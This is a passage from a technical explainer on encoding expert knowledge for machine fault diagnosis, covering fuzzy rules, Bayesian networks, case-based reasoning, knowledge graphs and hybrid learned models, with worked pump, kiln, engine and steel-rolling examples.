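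At 7 mm/s and 80 °C, vibration is high to degree 0.75 and the bearing is hot to degree 0.5. The rule "if vibration is high and the bearing is hot, then a bearing inspection is urgent" therefore holds to degree 0.5, because the usual convention for "and" is to take the smaller degree.

To turn this into a number, the program also needs a membership function for the conclusion. Suppose urgency goes from 0 to 10, and "urgent" rises from degree 0 at 5 to degree 1 at 10. Because the rule holds only to degree 0.5, the program cuts the slope off at that height. This leaves a ramp from 5 to 7.5, with an area of 0.625, and a flat top from 7.5 to 10, with an area of 1.25. The rule's output is the point that splits the total area of 1.875 in half, which is about 8.1.

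Other rules also affect the result. Suppose a second rule is that if vibration is normal, the inspection is not urgent. Vibration is normal to degree 0.25 (1 − 0.75). "Not urgent" falls from degree 1 at urgency 0 to degree 0 at urgency 5, and cutting this shape off at 0.25 adds an area of 1.09 at the low end of the scale. The point that halves the combined area is 7.0. If the bearing warms by one degree, to 81 °C, the answer moves to 7.1, whereas the plain rules would have switched to a different repair.

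Someone still has to choose where each slope starts and ends, and those choices determine what the words mean. Ioshchikhes, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Engineering With Large Language Models*, built a fuzzy system that ranks machines on a foam panel production line by how much energy they might save. It gave a priority of 0.9 out of 1 to a fan that used 8.3% of the line's energy while producing nothing. A reader who saw only the rules might not guess that 8.3% could lead to such a high priority.

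That system has two inputs with three terms each, which gives nine rules. Some are redundant, because high wasted energy always gives high priority and low wasted energy always gives low priority, regardless of wasted time. Four rules would express the same logic. Filling in a complete table is a good way to make an expert consider every combination, but the table is a poor way to store the result once there are more than three or four inputs.

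Degrees of membership are also easy to mistake for probabilities. At 7 mm/s and 80 °C, the corresponding rule for misalignment ("vibration is high and the bearing is not hot") holds to degree 0.5 as well, so the program would rate the two faults equally even if one were ten times as common as the other.

### Cement kilns, from 1978 to now

Fuzzy logic had its early industrial success in cement. A rotary kiln is a long, slightly tilted steel tube that turns once or twice a minute. Raw material takes three to four hours to travel down it and leaves as clinker, the main ingredient of cement. Operators have few reliable measurements and see the results of their adjustments late. Engineers had tried to control kilns with mathematical models since the mid-1960s, with "rather disappointing" results, according to *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up* (Ostergaard and Gadeberg, 1990),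 a patent for the Danish equipment maker F. L. Smidth.

Human kiln operators managed well enough with rules of thumb. Jantzen (1998), in *Fuzzy Supervisory Control*, reprints some from Peray and Waddell's 1972 textbook. Each rule depends on the state of the burning zone, the oxygen level and the temperature at the kiln's back end. If oxygen is low and the other two are OK, the operator should "decrease fuel rate slightly". If all three are OK, the operator should change nothing, but should not "get overconfident". Jantzen describes how L. P. Holmblad and J.-J. Østergaard (the Ostergaard of the patent) combined such rules with an idea from Assilian and Mamdani, who had controlled a small steam engine with fuzzy rules in 1974. The first trials at a cement plant took place in 1978, according to *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process*.

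In the worked example that the patent quotes from Holmblad and Østergaard's 1982 account, a deliberately simple controller adjusts the coal feed to keep oxygen near 1.6%. It has three rules: if oxygen is low, make a medium cut in coal; if it is OK, change nothing; if it is high, make a medium increase. A reading of 1.21% is low to degree 0.42, OK to degree 0.99 and high to degree 0. (Degrees need not add up to 1.) The controller cuts off the three output shapes at those heights and finds the point that halves their combined area, as with the pump, which gives a coal cut of 0.105 tonnes an hour. With a sharp limit, it could only have made a full medium cut or no change.

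A complete rule table is impractical for a real kiln. The patent's controller takes nine measurements, and with three terms for each, the table would need 3⁹ = 19,683 rules. F. L. Smidth avoided this by dividing the control strategy into objectives, such as stable operation, good clinker, high production and low fuel use, each with its own small set of rules. Because the objectives often conflict, engineers rank them, and a priority system determines how far the controller may act on each. Jantzen presents this as the core of the company's second-generation design. Dividing a problem into parts that interact little, and stating explicitly which part takes priority, is still the usual way to avoid combinatorial growth in the number of rules.

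F. L. Smidth sold the system from 1980. Ostergaard and Gadeberg report "on-line control figures" of 85–90%, presumably the share of running time under computer control. At first the system could take over only once a restarted kiln had reached 70–100% of its normal load. A later version, with about 50% more program lines, took over at 30–35%. A British rival, LINKman, also used rules and was running in 42 plants by 1992 (Haspel, *ABB‐LINKMAN CLASSIC CONTROLS CEMENT KILN LIKE AN EXPERT*). These reports come from people with a product to sell, and how long a controller stays switched on doesn't measure clinker quality. But operators can switch off a bad controller, so long use is reasonable evidence that the rules worked tolerably well.

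Most later rivals are based on models. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the kiln to forecast the effects of possible adjustments and picks the best. *Model predictive control of a rotary cement kiln* (Stadler, Poland and Gallestey, 2010) describes a version developed at the engineering company ABB. ABB's current kiln software uses both model predictive control and fuzzy logic, according to the company's *Advanced process control & analytics optimize cement kiln operation*. The models have also improved since the 1960s. In *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning*, Svensen, Hørsholt and colleagues (2026) simulate the hot section of a cement plant with 912 equations and use the simulator to tune conventional controllers. They tested the tuning only in the simulator, partly because experiments on a working kiln are expensive and plants often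 forbid them.

F. L. Smidth's cement business, which became Fuller Technologies in November 2025 (Fuller Technologies, *Pacific Avenue’s Acquisition of FLSmidth Cement Closes*, 2025), still sells a descendant of the 1980 product. Sampath (2026), in *Extending real-time optimization in cement production*, counts more than 40 live installations of the newest version, which has no fixed model of the kiln and reacts to how fast each measurement is changing. In a trial at a Spanish plant, the company added a "soft sensor", a learned model that estimates free lime, a measure of clinker quality. It gave an estimate every five minutes, while each laboratory result took up to two hours. Sampath (2026), in *Eliminating blind spots*, reports 25% less substandard clinker, but this figure comes from the seller and covers a single site.

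Suppliers disagree about what happened to fuzzy control in between. Sampath groups it with the fixed systems that lose accuracy as fuel, raw materials and equipment change, until some plants switch them off. *High-level control in cement production*, a 2020 article by Schmidt and Geibel, two employees of a company that sells fuzzy controllers, says that many companies had gone back to fuzzy logic because the models drifted. Fuzzy control is still in use, but neither side gives a count of plants, so its share of the world's kilns is unclear.

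Fuzzy logic's success with the kiln carries over only partly to diagnosis. A controller can make a partial cut in coal and adjust it after the next reading, but a compromise between two repairs is no help because a mechanic can't partly replace a bearing. Fuzzy logic is better for judging how urgent an inspection is than for identifying which of two faults a pump has.

### A Bayesian network

Choosing between faults is a question of probability. A Bayesian network represents the probabilities in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the pump, arrows run from bearing wear and from misalignment to both vibration and heat. Each fault has a prior, which is its probability before anyone looks at the symptoms. Each symptom has a probability for every combination of its causes.

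The second part is expensive. A symptom with *n* possible causes needs 2ⁿ probabilities, and no expert can sensibly supply a thousand numbers for a symptom with ten causes. The noisy-OR formula reduces this to *n* + 1. It treats every cause as having its own separate chance of producing the symptom:

P(symptom) = 1 − (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × …

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities for the causes that are present, and *b* is the background probability that something outside the model produces the symptom. The symptom is absent only if neither the background nor any of the causes present produces it, so the formula multiplies the probabilities that each does not produce it and subtracts the result from 1.

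Suppose the experts give these figures:

| | Prior | Causes vibration | Causes heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing wear | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Misalignment | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Background | – | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If both faults are present, the probability of vibration is 1 − 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The other combinations work the same way. The pump must be in one of four states, and multiplying along each row shows how likely that state is to occur together with the symptoms:

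| State of the pump | Prior | P(vibration) | Prior × vibration | P(heat) | Prior × vibration × heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 0.931 | 0.010 | 0.00931 | 0.020 | 0.00019 |
| Bearing wear only | 0.019 | 0.901 | 0.01712 | 0.804 | 0.01376 |
| Misalignment only | 0.049 | 0.604 | 0.02960 | 0.118 | 0.00349 |
| Both faults | 0.001 | 0.960 | 0.00096 | 0.824 | 0.00079 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.05699 | | 0.01823 |

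If the pump is vibrating and nobody has checked for heat, the probability of misalignment is (0.02960 + 0.00096) / 0.05699, or about 0.54, and the probability of bearing wear is 0.32. A rule that "vibration means bearing wear" would be wrong about two times in three because misalignment is more common, even though wear, when present, is much more likely than misalignment to cause vibration.

If the bearing is also hot, the last column applies and the order reverses, with bearing wear rising to 0.80 and misalignment falling to 0.23. These probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because both faults can be present at once. Heat is about seven times as likely with wear alone as with misalignment alone, which easily outweighs the difference in how common the two faults are.

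In the network, finding one fault can also make another less likely when both cause the same symptom. Suppose the pump vibrates, and a mechanic checks the shaft before anyone has measured the temperature. If the shaft is misaligned, the probability of bearing wear drops from 0.32 to 0.03, because the misalignment explains the vibration. If the shaft is aligned, the probability rises to 0.65. Getting this behaviour from if-then rules would take a separate rule for each possible finding.

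That drop to 0.03 relies on the model's assumption that the two faults arise independently, but a misaligned shaft puts extra load on the bearing and wears it out. A mechanic who trusted the 0.03 might leave a damaged bearing in place. Adding an arrow from misalignment to bearing wear would correct this, though it requires estimating another probability. Noisy-OR also cannot represent a cause that suppresses a symptom, or two causes that do harm only in combination. The network treats "vibrating" and "hot" as yes-or-no facts, so it brings back the limits of 6 mm/s and 80 °C unless the builder gives each symptom more levels.

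Elicited probabilities can make a result look more precise than it is. A calculated probability of 0.5362 for misalignment is no more reliable than the figures used to calculate it. Suppose the prior of 0.02 for bearing wear came from finding two worn bearings in 100 inspections. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate then runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Doubling the prior to 0.04, well inside that range, changes the most likely fault given vibration alone from misalignment to bearing wear, with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.49 respectively. When heat is also present, bearing wear is the most likely fault under either prior, at 0.80 or 0.89. A builder should vary each doubtful number this way, keep the conclusions that don't change, and treat the others as a reason to take another measurement.

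### Past cases

Some experts diagnose by remembering a similar machine and cannot supply rules or probabilities. Case-based reasoning imitates this by storing past problems with their confirmed causes. Given a new problem, the program retrieves the most similar case, proposes the same diagnosis, lets the mechanic correct it, and stores the outcome as a new case.

The result depends on how the program measures similarity. Suppose the pump is at 7 mm/s and 80 °C, and the store holds two cases. In case A, a pump at 7.2 mm/s and 83 °C had a worn bearing. In case B, a pump at 6.8 mm/s and 71 °C was misaligned. Millimetres per second and degrees are not comparable, so the program first divides each difference by a typical spread, say 4 mm/s and 20 °C. The distance to case A is then √(0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.16, and the distance to case B is √(0.05² + 0.45²) = 0.45. Case A is closer, so the program suggests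 a worn bearing.

Suppose we also know that the new pump was reassembled the day before, as was the pump in case B but not the one in case A. If a mismatch counts as 1, the distance to A rises to 1.01, the distance to B stays at 0.45, and the program suggests misalignment. An experienced fitter would probably agree, because it is easy to misalign a shaft during reassembly. Case-based reasoning saves the expert from writing rules, but someone still needs much of the same expertise to decide which facts to record and how much weight to give each one.

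Cases preserve detail that rules leave out, and a mechanic can judge a past case more easily than a probability. Case-based reasoning is of little help with a fault that has never happened, and it repeats old mistakes if the stored causes were wrong. It also needs someone to enter the true cause after every repair, a step busy crews often skip.

### Ontologies and knowledge graphs

Rules, probabilities and cases for one pump do not automatically apply to the next. A knowledge graph is designed for reuse. It stores short statements that link two things, for example "pump 12 has part bearing 12A", "bearing wear affects bearings" and "bearing wear is indicated by vibration". An ontology defines the vocabulary: which kinds of thing exist, how they relate, and what follows from that, such as that every centrifugal pump is a rotating machine. Logical rules can then refer to kinds of machine instead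 of individual ones:

If *x* is a rotating machine, *b* is a bearing in *x*, *x* is vibrating and *b* is hot, then suspect wear in *b*.

This one rule covers every pump, fan and motor in the plant, including those that arrive next year. Software can also follow the links in either direction, which makes diagnosis easier than with FMECA tables. Starting from "vibration", it finds every failure mode that vibration indicates. *IndustryAssetEQA* (2026) describes a graph built from such failure tables and maintenance documents. The graph has 63 failure modes, 210 entities and 1,004 relations across nine categories of equipment, from rotating machinery to subsea systems, and is not tied to any one plant's data.

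For the two-fault pump, the graph loses the numbers, so a query for what vibration indicates returns bearing wear and misalignment without showing which is more likely. In OWL, a widely used ontology language, a statement that is absent from the graph is also treated as unknown, not false. A rule for misalignment that requires a bearing that is not hot will therefore do nothing until someone records that the bearing is not hot. This is a sensible precaution, but most databases do the opposite and treat absent statements as false.

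The University of Strathclyde group behind the boiler feed pump rules has also tried to make expert knowledge outlast the software that uses it. In *Knowledge Graphs for the use of capturing engineering expertise*, Manning (2024) argues that engineers' knowledge is usually tied to one program and has to be collected again for the next. The test case is the heavy-water filters in CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Stations replace these filters on a fixed schedule, although they clog with use, not age. The pressure difference across a filter, which shows its condition, stays stable for a long time and then rises steeply. However, the records contain misreadings and gaps from outages, and they do not mark when a filter was replaced.

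Manning, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Condition-Based Maintenance in Nuclear Systems*, put the whole analysis into the graph. Some nodes hold data points, linked to the station and the part of the reactor they came from. Others hold rules, such as raising an alarm when the rescaled pressure exceeds 0.7, linked to the expertise behind them. Others hold software. The data pass through a function that rescales them, another that detects spikes, and then the rules, and each step writes its result back into the graph. An engineer can find out why the program marked a point as the end of a filter's life by following the links back through each step to the expert's rule. The graph can also be used to infer when outages happened, according to *Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for explainable predictive maintenance strategies* (2024), the abstract for the same talk.

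This design is good for traceability. A limit of 0.7 is as brittle in a graph as in a spreadsheet, but it is easier to find, question and change in the graph. The evidence on reliability is limited. Manning had only eight complete filter lives on record, and proposes to predict a filter's decline by finding the most similar past ones, which is close to case-based reasoning. The group has shown the graph working on one type of filter, so reuse on other equipment is still an aim.

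*Knowledge-driven Artificial Intelligence in Steelmaking* (Beden, 2023) describes an ontology of cold rolling built for Tata Steel's works at Port Talbot in Wales. In cold rolling, heavy rolls squeeze steel strip thinner without heating it first. The rolls wear and need regrinding, and database tables hold the records of rolls, grindings and storage. Beden mapped those tables to the ontology so that users can look up a roll and its history without knowing which table holds the data. The company's domain experts checked the ontology, and an automatic scanner looked for common design errors. Beden also used the ontology for condition-based maintenance, and later turned a random forest, a kind of learned model, into logical rules that run on the ontology. The immediate benefit was access to scattered data, which a plant may well need before it can diagnose anything.

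Graphs are slow to build and can go out of date. In *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* (2024), a paper from a European manufacturing project, Krause, Paulheim and colleagues point out that designers usually fix a graph's structure before the system runs, even though production conditions keep changing. They argue for starting with a coarser structure that people on the shop floor can refine later. This makes the graph more adaptable but also lets more people introduce errors.

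### Choosing a form

The choice of encoding depends first on how many faults share symptoms. If each fault has its own distinct pattern, if-then rules in a spreadsheet are enough, and anything more elaborate will mostly add work. If several faults produce the same symptoms, or can occur together, the diagnosis depends on how common each one is. A Bayesian network handles this best, but it is worthwhile only if the experts or the records can supply rough probabilities. Fuzzy rules suit a different kind of uncertainty, where everyone agrees on the facts but a term such as "high" has no sharp boundary. They work best when the output is also a matter of degree, such as a valve position or an inspection priority.

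The need for explanation rarely rules out a way of encoding knowledge, but different users are satisfied by different explanations. A rule shows which limits a reading crossed, and a past case gives the mechanic something to compare with the machine on the bench. A Bayesian network can show how much each symptom raised or lowered a probability, which suits a reliability engineer but may not persuade a fitter.

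Who will edit the knowledge matters at least as much, because every plant changes. The work of adding one new fault differs a good deal between the forms:

| Form | What a new fault requires | Who can usually add it |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules | A rule with its limits, and a check for conflicts with old rules | A maintenance engineer |
| Fuzzy rules | A rule, and possibly new membership functions | An engineer, with help from whoever tuned the system |
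| Bayesian network | A prior, and a probability for each symptom it causes | Someone comfortable with probability |
| Past cases | At least one repair with a confirmed cause | The technician who closes the job |
| Knowledge graph | A new entity and its links | An engineer for entities, a specialist for the ontology |

Builders can also combine forms. *Fault Diagnosis for Key Nuclear Power Plant Systems and Equipment* (2026) pairs a knowledge graph with a Bayesian network. The two fit well because the graph lists which faults connect to which symptoms, and the network adds how strong each connection is. *Nuclear Fusion Knowledge Graph Guided Edge-Localized Mode Recognition on EAST* (2026), on detecting a plasma instability in a Chinese fusion experiment, adds a memory of 100 past experimental runs to its graph, because the graph covers the general physics but not the full variety of real runs.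 Each extra form also adds maintenance work. Before committing to any of them, a plant can try writing down ten awkward faults from its own history in two different forms, and it will usually find exceptions that don't fit within the first few.

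## Combining expert knowledge with a learned model

A plant with both experienced people and years of records can build a hybrid system. The main decision is where in the system to use the expert knowledge, because that affects what the knowledge can improve and how much harm a wrong rule can do.

A useful vocabulary comes from von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, a survey of ways to add knowledge to training. They classify a system by the source of its knowledge, the form in which people have written it down, and the point at which it enters. Sources range from physics, which experiments have tested, to expert knowledge, which may rest only on the agreement of experienced specialists. Forms include equations, logic rules, simulation results and knowledge graphs. The rule that a hot, vibrating bearing is probably worn has an expert source and a logical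 form, but it could enter at several points:

| Where the knowledge enters | Example for a pump | Does it still act after training? |
|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Rules label old records as worn or healthy | No |
| Features | A formula turns raw readings into an estimate of wear | Yes |
| Training objective | A prediction that breaks a rule costs extra | No |
| Structure | A rule sets some of the network's connections | Partly |
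| Output check | A rule blocks or replaces an implausible prediction | Yes |

von Rueden and colleagues count feature design as ordinary machine learning, because the engineer's knowledge gets mixed into the model and nobody can easily separate it again. It has its own row here because it is so common in maintenance. The last column matters when a rule changes. If the rule acted only during training, correcting it means training the model again.

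### Rules that label the data

Experts can improve a model before training by pointing out bad records. They may know that readings from the first ten minutes after start-up mean little, or which failure dates in the log are unreliable.

A bigger problem is the shortage of labels, since a plant may have years of vibration data but only a few dozen confirmed faults. Experts can label old records by hand, but it is faster to write a few rules and apply each one to every record. Each rule is sometimes wrong, so a program combines the labels they produce, giving more weight to the more accurate rules.

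Suppose a temperature rule is right 90% of the time, a vibration rule 70%, and a rule based on operators' comments 60%. For one record, the temperature rule labels the bearing healthy and the other two label it worn, so a simple majority would label it worn. The weighted vote gives each rule a weight of ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), where *a* is the rule's accuracy, so the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. The total for "worn" is 0.85 + 0.41 − 2.20 = −0.94, and the probability of wear is 1 / (1 + e^0.94) = 0.28. This assumes that worn and healthy bearings are equally common. If only one record in 50 shows wear, the total drops by ln 49 = 3.89, and the probability falls below 1%.

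The program can estimate the rules' accuracies without confirmed labels, from how often the rules agree. It scores each agreement between two rules as +1 and each disagreement as −1, and averages the scores over all records. If the rules make mistakes independently, and each is as reliable on worn bearings as on healthy ones, the average for two rules with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ is (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1). The three pairs of rules give averages of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. For the temperature rule, (2*a* − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so *a* = 0.9.

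The assumption that the rules err independently is doubtful. A loose mounting both shakes the pump and prompts operators to complain, so the vibration and comment rules will tend to make the same mistakes. Their agreement will then make both look more accurate than they are.

The learned model then trains on the probabilities instead of firm labels. It can use parts of the signal that no rule uses, so it may become more accurate than the rules that labelled its data. But if all the rules share a mistake, the model will probably learn it too.

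Physics can also supply labels. Lee and Kim (2025), whose work Hamilton and Ali review, derived labels from a machine's rotating speed and trained a neural network on them. They combined its output with six standard vibration statistics, such as the peak and the average. Precision and recall were above 95% under varying operating conditions, although the training data came without labels. A simulation can produce labelled examples of faults that a plant has never had. But simulated signals can be cleaner than real ones, so a model trained on them may do badly on a real pump.

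### Physical models as inputs

A physical model calculates what a machine's readings should be. Its errors are often systematic, so a learned model can correct them:

corrected prediction = physical model + learned correction

Suppose a formula gives an outlet pressure of 158 bar for a pump at a certain speed and flow. Records from when the pump was healthy show that the formula is usually 7 bar too high in those conditions, so the corrected prediction is 151 bar. If the gauge now shows 143 bar, the pump is 8 bar below its normal pressure, not 15. The engineer can set a tighter alarm limit because it no longer has to allow for the formula's error. The correction should use only records from healthy pumps, because with records from worn pumps it would include some of the pressure drop that the alarm is supposed to detect.

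In another study that Hamilton and Ali review, Stiefelmaier and colleagues (2024) made this kind of correction with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It worked better than the physical model alone, but no better than a similar design based on principal component analysis, a much simpler method. The benefit came from correcting the physical model and did not require a neural network.

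A physical model can also estimate quantities that no sensor measures. Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Fusing physics-based and deep learning models for prognostics*, used one to predict how many flights a turbofan engine had left. The difficulty with engine data is that a temperature changes with altitude and throttle as well as with wear. Their method separates these effects in four steps:

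1. The physical model takes the flight conditions and three health parameters, which describe the efficiency and flow of the engine's turbines, and calculates the expected sensor readings.
2. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as measurements arrive, adjusts the health parameters until the calculated readings match the measured ones.
3. The adjusted model calculates 11 further quantities that have no sensor, such as air flows inside the engine.
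4. A neural network receives all of this along with the original readings, 50 inputs instead of 20, and predicts the remaining flights.

The researchers trained on six simulated engines and tested on three others, using flight conditions recorded on real commercial jets. Two of the test engines flew shorter and lower routes than any engine in the training set. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large misses, in flights:

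| Type of neural network | Sensor readings only | With the physical model |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 7.89 | 4.22 |
| Recurrent | 5.02 | 4.40 |
| Convolutional | 4.95 | 4.14 |

The physics helped the feed-forward network most. The recurrent and convolutional networks process 500 seconds of data at a time, and apparently could get much of the same information from the readings. Even so, adding the physics extended the convolutional network's prediction horizon from about 16 to 37 flights. The horizon is the number of flights before failure from which the network's error stays within five flights. This is probably the study's most useful result for a maintenance planner. The hybrid also needed less data. When the researchers trained on only three engines, its error rose from 4.14 to 4.22, while the error of the network without physics rose from 4.95 to 5.97. They had tuned the networks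 for the version without physics, so the comparison was, if anything, unfair to the hybrid.

The main reason for caution is that the engines were simulated with NASA's C-MAPSS, and the physical model was a neural network trained to imitate that simulator. The physical model was therefore close to correct by construction, which it would not be for a real engine. There were also only three test engines.

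Arias Chao and colleagues repeated the test on an older NASA set with 519 simulated engines, where the convolutional network's error fell from 19.5 to 16.0. They also noticed that 12 of the columns in this set are outputs of the simulator's physical model rather than measurements. Earlier studies had treated them as sensor readings, so some supposedly data-driven results had already relied on physics.

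Later work does not always use physical inputs. *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023) reports that the winners of a 2021 competition, which used newer simulated engines with seven kinds of failure, relied on deep learning that learned its own features. The dataset contained many engines run to failure, and a physical model adds least when such data is plentiful. Simulated engines remain a standard test, and *CruiseBench* (2026) is a new benchmark based on them.

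### Penalties during training

Training lowers a total penalty, as it did for the locomotive's logistic regression. A designer can add a second term to that total for breaking a rule:

loss = data error + λ × rule violation

The number λ (lambda) sets the weight of the rule relative to the data. Suppose a model predicts the remaining life of bearings, and an expert's rule is that a bearing above 90 °C has at most 100 hours left. For one hot bearing, the model predicts 160 hours, but the bearing failed after 90 hours. In units of 100 hours, the data error is (1.6 − 0.9)² = 0.49 and the rule violation is (1.6 − 1.0)² = 0.36. With λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.67.

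The slope of the loss determines how strongly training corrects the prediction. Here the slope is 2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.0, compared with 1.4 from the data alone, so the rule strengthens the correction. Once the prediction drops below 100 hours, the violation is zero and only the data contribute to the slope.

The rule term can be calculated without knowing a bearing's true remaining life. If the crew replaced a hot bearing before it failed, nobody knows how long it would have lasted, so the data error can't be calculated. The rule term still adds a penalty of 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 for a prediction of 160 hours. Von Rueden and colleagues point out that such a term can guide training on unlabelled records, which is valuable in a plant that replaces most parts early.

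Penalties also work when experts know the direction of an effect but not its size, as did the engineers who described the boiler feed pumps. The program can take a record, raise the bearing temperature by ten degrees, and penalize the model if the predicted life gets longer. Nordsieck reports that Kurnatowski and colleagues (2021) used such constraints for bending glass and hardening sheet metal.

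For a logic rule, the designer must first convert "true" and "false" into degrees, as in fuzzy logic. One formula that Hamilton and Ali list gives "if *A* then *B*" a truth of min(1, 1 − *A* + *B*). Suppose the conditions for a worn bearing hold to degree 0.9, but the model puts the probability of wear at 0.3. The rule is then true to degree 0.4, so the penalty is 0.6. A second formula gives a truth of 1 when *B* is at least *A*, and otherwise a truth of *B*. If *A* is 0.31 and *B* falls from 0.31 to 0.30, the penalty rises from 0 to 0.01 under the first formula and from 0 to 0.70 under the second. Training proceeds by small adjustments and generally works better without such jumps.

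The clearest industrial result in Hamilton and Ali's review is for a chiller plant, which makes cold water for cooling. Ren and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on the plant's data, so that a poorly reconstructed reading would signal a fault. They added a penalty for reconstructions that broke the laws of thermodynamics. The false positive rate was 77.4% lower than with an ordinary autoencoder, and the fault detection rate was 14% higher. The two rarely improve together, because a stricter alarm usually misses more faults. They probably did here because the laws of thermodynamics hold for every chiller, while few expert rules apply so reliably.

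Nordsieck tested penalties based on operators' rules, using the 3D printing data described earlier and synthetic data. The task was to predict an operator's next settings from the current ones and the quality of the part. In the rule-based design, a program applies the relevant rules to the current settings, which gives a second set of suggested settings. The loss is then

loss = (1 − λ) × distance from the operator's settings + λ × distance from the rules' settings

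The embedding-based design stores the rules in a knowledge graph, and a program converts the relevant part of the graph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The penalty measures how far the network's internal representation is from the embedding, after a small extra network has translated one into the other. Both designs use the rules only during training, not when the network makes predictions.

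With all the printing data, the rule-based design had 38.7% less error than a plain network, and the embedding-based design had 24.0% less. Nordsieck had expected the advantage to grow as data became scarcer, but on the printing data it shrank. With a quarter of the data, the rule-based design was 6.0% worse than the plain network. On the synthetic data, the advantage grew as expected, from 1.9% with the full set to 5.7% with a quarter of it.

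The 38.7% is less impressive than it looks, because the plain network was probably a weak baseline. Its error barely changed as the amount of printing data varied, so it was learning little from extra examples. The rule-based design's remaining error was also slightly more than it would have been with one of the 46 settings completely wrong and the others exactly right. Still, the rule-based design beat the embedding-based one in almost every comparison, so a plant that already has its rules in a usable form has little reason to convert them into embeddings for this purpose.

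Neither design handled relationships absent from the training data better than the plain network did. Nordsieck suggests that this is because the rules are not used in prediction. If so, a plant that wants rules to help in unfamiliar conditions should add them at a point where they still affect predictions after training.

### Rules in the structure of the model

A designer can also build the rules into the network itself. An early method, the knowledge-based artificial neural network, turns each rule into a neuron. For the rule "if vibration is high and the bearing is hot, then the bearing is worn", the neuron could calculate

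*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 4 × vibration + 4 × heat − 6

and each symptom is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With both symptoms *p* is 0.88, with one it is 0.12, and with neither it is 0.002, so the neuron behaves much like the rule. The designer then adds some spare neurons for patterns that no rule covers, changes all the weights slightly at random, and trains the network on data. The network starts from the expert's opinion instead of from nothing, which helps when examples are few. But training can change the rule. If the weights end up at 7 and 1, heat hardly matters any more, and no expert has approved that version.

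This is one of several neuro-symbolic architectures, which join a neural network to explicit logic or rules. Hamilton and Ali sort them into three types:

- Nested: one part runs inside the other. A maintenance planner written as rules might call a neural network to estimate the chance that a bearing fails within 200 hours, then schedule the repair so that both backup pumps are never off together.
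- Cooperative: a neural part and a symbolic part take turns, and the errors of one help to train the other.
- Compiled: the knowledge becomes part of the network, through its neurons, its training loss or the way it represents objects as lists of numbers.

Some researchers consider compiled designs the most promising for maintenance, mainly because an engineer may be able to read the finished network. Li and colleagues (2024), for example, built a "Deep Expert Network" for bearing faults. It passes signal-processing results through a layer of fuzzy logic, and the researchers then prune the network to a small tree that shows how it gets from the data to the diagnosis. It was slightly more accurate than the opaque networks they compared it with. However, its expert knowledge consisted of standard calculations such as Fourier transforms, not rules from mechanics.

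Some model structures guarantee that predictions obey a physical law. A Hamiltonian neural network learns a system's total energy and derives the motion from it, so its predictions always conserve energy. That guarantee applies to closed systems, but real pumps lose energy to friction. Extended versions allow for such losses, and Hamilton and Ali see potential in them for rotating machinery. Logic tensor networks represent objects as lists of numbers and logical statements as functions of those lists. They become impractical for large sets of objects or rules because the number of combinations grows too fast.

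There is still little evidence for these architectures in maintenance. Hamilton and Ali argue for them but acknowledge that few applications exist. Of the more than 3,000 maintenance studies they selected, only 18 mentioned ontologies or knowledge graphs, which are among the most obvious sources of symbols. Many of the results they cite come from public bearing or engine data. The chiller study is more persuasive than most because its data came from a working plant.

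### Checks on the output

The simplest hybrid leaves the learned model unchanged and applies rules to its output. A veto blocks a prediction that breaks a rule and may pass the case to an engineer, and an override replaces the prediction. If the model predicts that a bearing at 95 °C will last another 160 hours, and this breaks a rule, a veto withholds the estimate, while an override might change it to 100 hours or raise an alarm. These checks apply to every prediction, whereas a model trained with a penalty for breaking rules can still break them.

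The system described earlier raised 28 alarms, of which 8 were correct, and missed 2 faults. Suppose engineers add a veto on alarms during start-up, and it removes 12 false alarms and 1 correct one. Precision rises from 28.6% to 7 / 15 = 46.7%, recall falls from 80% to 70%, and the F1 score rises from 0.42 to 0.56. A veto can never raise recall, because it only removes alarms. Engineers could instead use an override that adds alarms, which can never lower recall but may add false alarms. The choice depends on whether missed faults or false alarms do more harm at the plant. Checks like these can also restrict what a language model recommends, and a safety assessor can examine them more easily than a network's weights.

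*Steelmaking Predictive Analytics Based on Random Forest and Semantic Reasoning* (Beden, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for cold rolling that combines a learned model with expert rules to advise the operator whether to stop and regrind the rolls. Steelworks usually regrind them after a certain tonnage, whatever their condition. A roll starts at 600 mm in diameter and is scrapped near 520 mm. A normal grinding removes about 0.2 mm, but a damaged roll can lose more than 10 mm at once.

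The system's learned part is a random forest of 20 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record and classifies the roll as "bad", "good" or "best", and the forest uses the majority result. The researchers trained it on 80% of their 9,781 records. The forest was right 78% of the time. A program then converted every path through every tree into a logical rule. For example, one tree's rule classifies a roll as "best" if it is past its 53rd grinding, is no more than 573.4 mm across and has a surface roughness of at most 0.81. The program produced 25,657 rules, which gave the same answers as the forest on batches of 100 records.

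Rules drawn from interviews and questionnaires with the plant's experts then use the forest's classification as one of their conditions. For example, if the classification is "bad" and any of the last five grindings removed more than 0.5 mm, the system warns of the highest risk and recommends limiting the tonnage to 2,500.

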